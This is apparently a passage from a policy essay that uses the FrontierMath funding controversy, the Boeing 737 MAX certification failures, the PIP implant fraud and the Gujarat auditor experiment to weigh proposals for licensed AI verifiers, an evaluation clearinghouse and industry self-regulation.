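In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new, unpublished mathematics problems. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

A month later, a post on the online forum LessWrong drew attention to the arrangement. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

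Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company hadn't trained on FrontierMath or on data aimed at it, and had downloaded the problems long after it finalized o3's training data. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

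In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own isn't evidence of cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its test, and Epoch had since enlarged the set of problems.

Epoch also kept the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, so that it could check for contamination. That is a sensible precaution, but it can detect only a large effect. Suppose a model scores about 25% on both 250 problems that the company has seen and 50 that it hasn't, with one run of each. The margin of error for the difference is:

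1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.13

A leak that raised the score on the 250 problems by ten percentage points could therefore go unnoticed. A company can also benefit from access to the problems without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

No public evidence contradicts OpenAI's account. But most readers in December 2024 couldn't allow for the company's access, because the contract had kept them from knowing about it. A public body should refuse any contract that hides who paid for a benchmark, and should get written promises about training.

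### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let engineers at aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint those engineers individually, and they reported to the FAA on this part of their work. In 2009 it gave Boeing a broader authorisation, under which Boeing selected the employees who acted for the FAA and Boeing managers supervised them.

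In its 2020 investigation of the 737 MAX, the House Transportation Committee reported that about 45 FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 of these delegates. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In the original design, it operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees.

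Boeing didn't send the FAA's certification engineers an updated safety assessment that covered this change. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the new version, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't know about it. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House committee found that at least four of the delegates knew about the session, but found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

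In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The MAX entered service in 2017. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two flights, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

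Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each new delegate individually and assign its own safety advisers to them.
- Managers who put improper pressure on delegates face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input, and about later changes to it.
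- The FAA may not delegate findings on certain new and safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against delegates. The FAA can also withdraw one power without ending the whole arrangement. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that power in September 2025.

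AI developers could likewise fail to report a change, and they change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. A duty to report changes therefore matters even more for AI.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world until 2010. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Up to about 400,000 women received PIP implants, and a British government review found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

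The implants had European approval. PIP had hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its design documents and quality management system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so employees had time to hide the industrial silicone. It never ordered tests of the implants or examined the company's business records, and EU law didn't expressly require either.

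French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in 2013.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German patient's case that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. They did have to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed the patient's claim because it saw no such evidence.

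French courts were stricter. In 2018, France's highest court overturned a ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, pointing out that PIP's records could have revealed a mismatch between the approved gel it bought and the implants it sold. In 2021, the Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. These visits are infrequent, but manufacturers can no longer rely on having time to hide evidence.

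A surprise check of an AI model can be much cheaper than a visit to a factory. A tester can open an ordinary customer account under another name and compare the model customers get with the one the developer submitted. If the submitted model refused 40 of 100 cyber tasks and the one on sale refuses only five of them, the tester has found a problem without entering the company's offices. This wouldn't work for models a company uses only internally, so the tester would need a legal right to inspect those without notice.

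### When delegation works

The usual argument for delegation is that a regulator can't redo all of a company's work. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the delegates' work itself. Delegation also has a better record than the MAX alone suggests. US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and delegates helped certify many of the aircraft they flew.

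A company's own staff may also find faults that outside testers would miss. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report on AI accountability by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, acknowledges that pressure to open internal tests to outsiders could make companies examine themselves less rigorously. It also warns that organizations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. A sensible regulator would let the developer do most of the testing but keep the choice of which results to check.

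The clearest evidence on how to organise such checks comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59% did. In a two-year trial with 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions.

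The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. But it suggests that outside auditors can be honest if the companies they inspect can't choose them or stop their pay.

Even a few repeat checks can help. Suppose a private laboratory marks five of 100 cyber tasks as failures when the transcripts show that the model succeeded. If a public body rereads ten of the 100 transcripts, chosen at random, it has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five errors. If the laboratory makes five such errors in each of three reports, and the public body rereads ten transcripts from each, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 80%. But the public body needs staff who can interpret the transcripts, and it must be willing to act on what they find.

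These cases suggest that delegation works when the regulator knows enough to disagree, the delegate can safely report bad news, and someone repeats part of the work without warning. The US government's review of cryptographic modules, described earlier, meets most of these conditions, even though vendors hire and pay the laboratories. In AI evaluation, fewer answers can be checked objectively, so the tester's independence matters more.

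### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals would create new testers for AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which was broader than their later *FRONTIER Act*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, proposed a clearinghouse in September, and some in industry and the White House favour a self-regulatory organisation.

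| Proposal | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who can withdraw its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | CAISI |
| *FRONTIER Act* | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| FAS clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a common fund | Presumably the clearinghouse |
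| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation | Its members | Undecided |

The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the first of these. A developer of leading models with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a private verifier licensed by CAISI. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That is more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress thought the centre needed, although the money would also have to cover supervising the verifiers.

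Trahan's office argues in *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that government can't keep up with the technology and industry can't be trusted to assess itself, though Fathom isn't neutral because it promotes this model. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five leading developers, and suggests that government could therefore assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

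The small number of customers is a serious problem for any private verifier. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when a firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years in a row. A verifier whose only clients were the five developers, all paying equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each. If it had only two clients paying equal fees, it would lose half its income if it upset either of them.

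*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), published in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also limit how CAISI could use what it learned. The centre could not release information from a company without the company's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. But CAISI would also have to refer problems found in audits for enforcement, so a court might have to decide which provision applied. The section that establishes the centre would expire after three years, which could leave the verifiers without a supervisor.

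Transformer reported that disagreement over how far the draft would override state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors then moved some of its provisions into separate bills. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

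The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its protections are better than those described in the June draft's summary. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

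Developers would still choose their verifiers, and a developer dissatisfied with one could look for another. But the Under Secretary could order a licensed verifier to reproduce an earlier finding. If the Under Secretary regularly gave that job to a verifier the developer hadn't hired, which the bill would allow but not require, the checks would resemble those in Gujarat.

Other parts of the bill are more worrying. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That judgment is partly political, and the developer would be paying the verifier to make it. Developers would have to hire a verifier only from about a year after the government had licensed one with spare capacity, so if no applicant met the bill's demanding standard, they would never have to hire one.

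Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules couldn't be guilty of it. Some protection is defensible, because few firms would accept the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But with this much immunity, a careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who could revoke it, and revocation would be awkward if only two or three verifiers existed.

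### A clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would not choose their own auditors, so an auditor that reported bad results would still get its next assignment.

The funding is the weak part because the fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad audit could decline to pay, or leave after receiving one. A compulsory charge, like the one suggested earlier for CAISI, would prevent this. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, already gets most of its money from such a charge on companies and brokers.

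Assigning auditors would also meet resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency rated certain complex investments, because banks had been picking agencies that gave them good ratings. Congress replaced the plan with a study and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never introduced such a system.

The clearinghouse would need protection from politicians too. The FAS paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and presents supervised private auditors as a partial answer. But a government that could replace the head of the clearinghouse could still influence which auditor got a sensitive job. Assigning auditors at random would help if the clearinghouse published its method and the pool was large enough to make the result hard to predict. *Proposals for Third-Party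 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, adds that outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest but still struggle, under any design, to build tests that measure what they intend.

### Self-regulation

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body on 14 July 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that he wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Daws reports that the self-regulatory organisation Clayton may allow is part of a plan to carry out a White House accord with six AI developers.

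FINRA shows that an industry can fund its regulator without controlling it. FINRA's own employees inspect brokers, most of its board members come from outside the industry, and the SEC has to approve most changes to its rules. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

An AI version of FINRA would have far fewer members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can withstand a dispute with almost any of them. If six developers shared the costs of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget. If membership were voluntary, a developer that disliked the body's findings could leave and keep selling its models.

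The American nuclear industry, which has few companies, is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they knew that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. Their shared insurer considers the institute's ratings, and a government regulator can close an unsafe plant. But the institute keeps its ratings confidential, so the public has to rely on the regulator for an assessment of each plant.

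AI developers also have some interest in each other's safety, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete to release models first, whereas most electricity companies didn't compete directly in 1979. A self-regulatory body could therefore help developers share information about attacks or agree on how to report a test, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a member had failed one.

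Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who audits the auditors under the White House accord (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that required them, but the question is fair. FINRA answers to the SEC, which can overrule it. An AI body would also need a public supervisor with similar powers and enough technical staff to use them. If CAISI took on that job, its staff would have to overrule a body funded by the same companies they ask for access to models.
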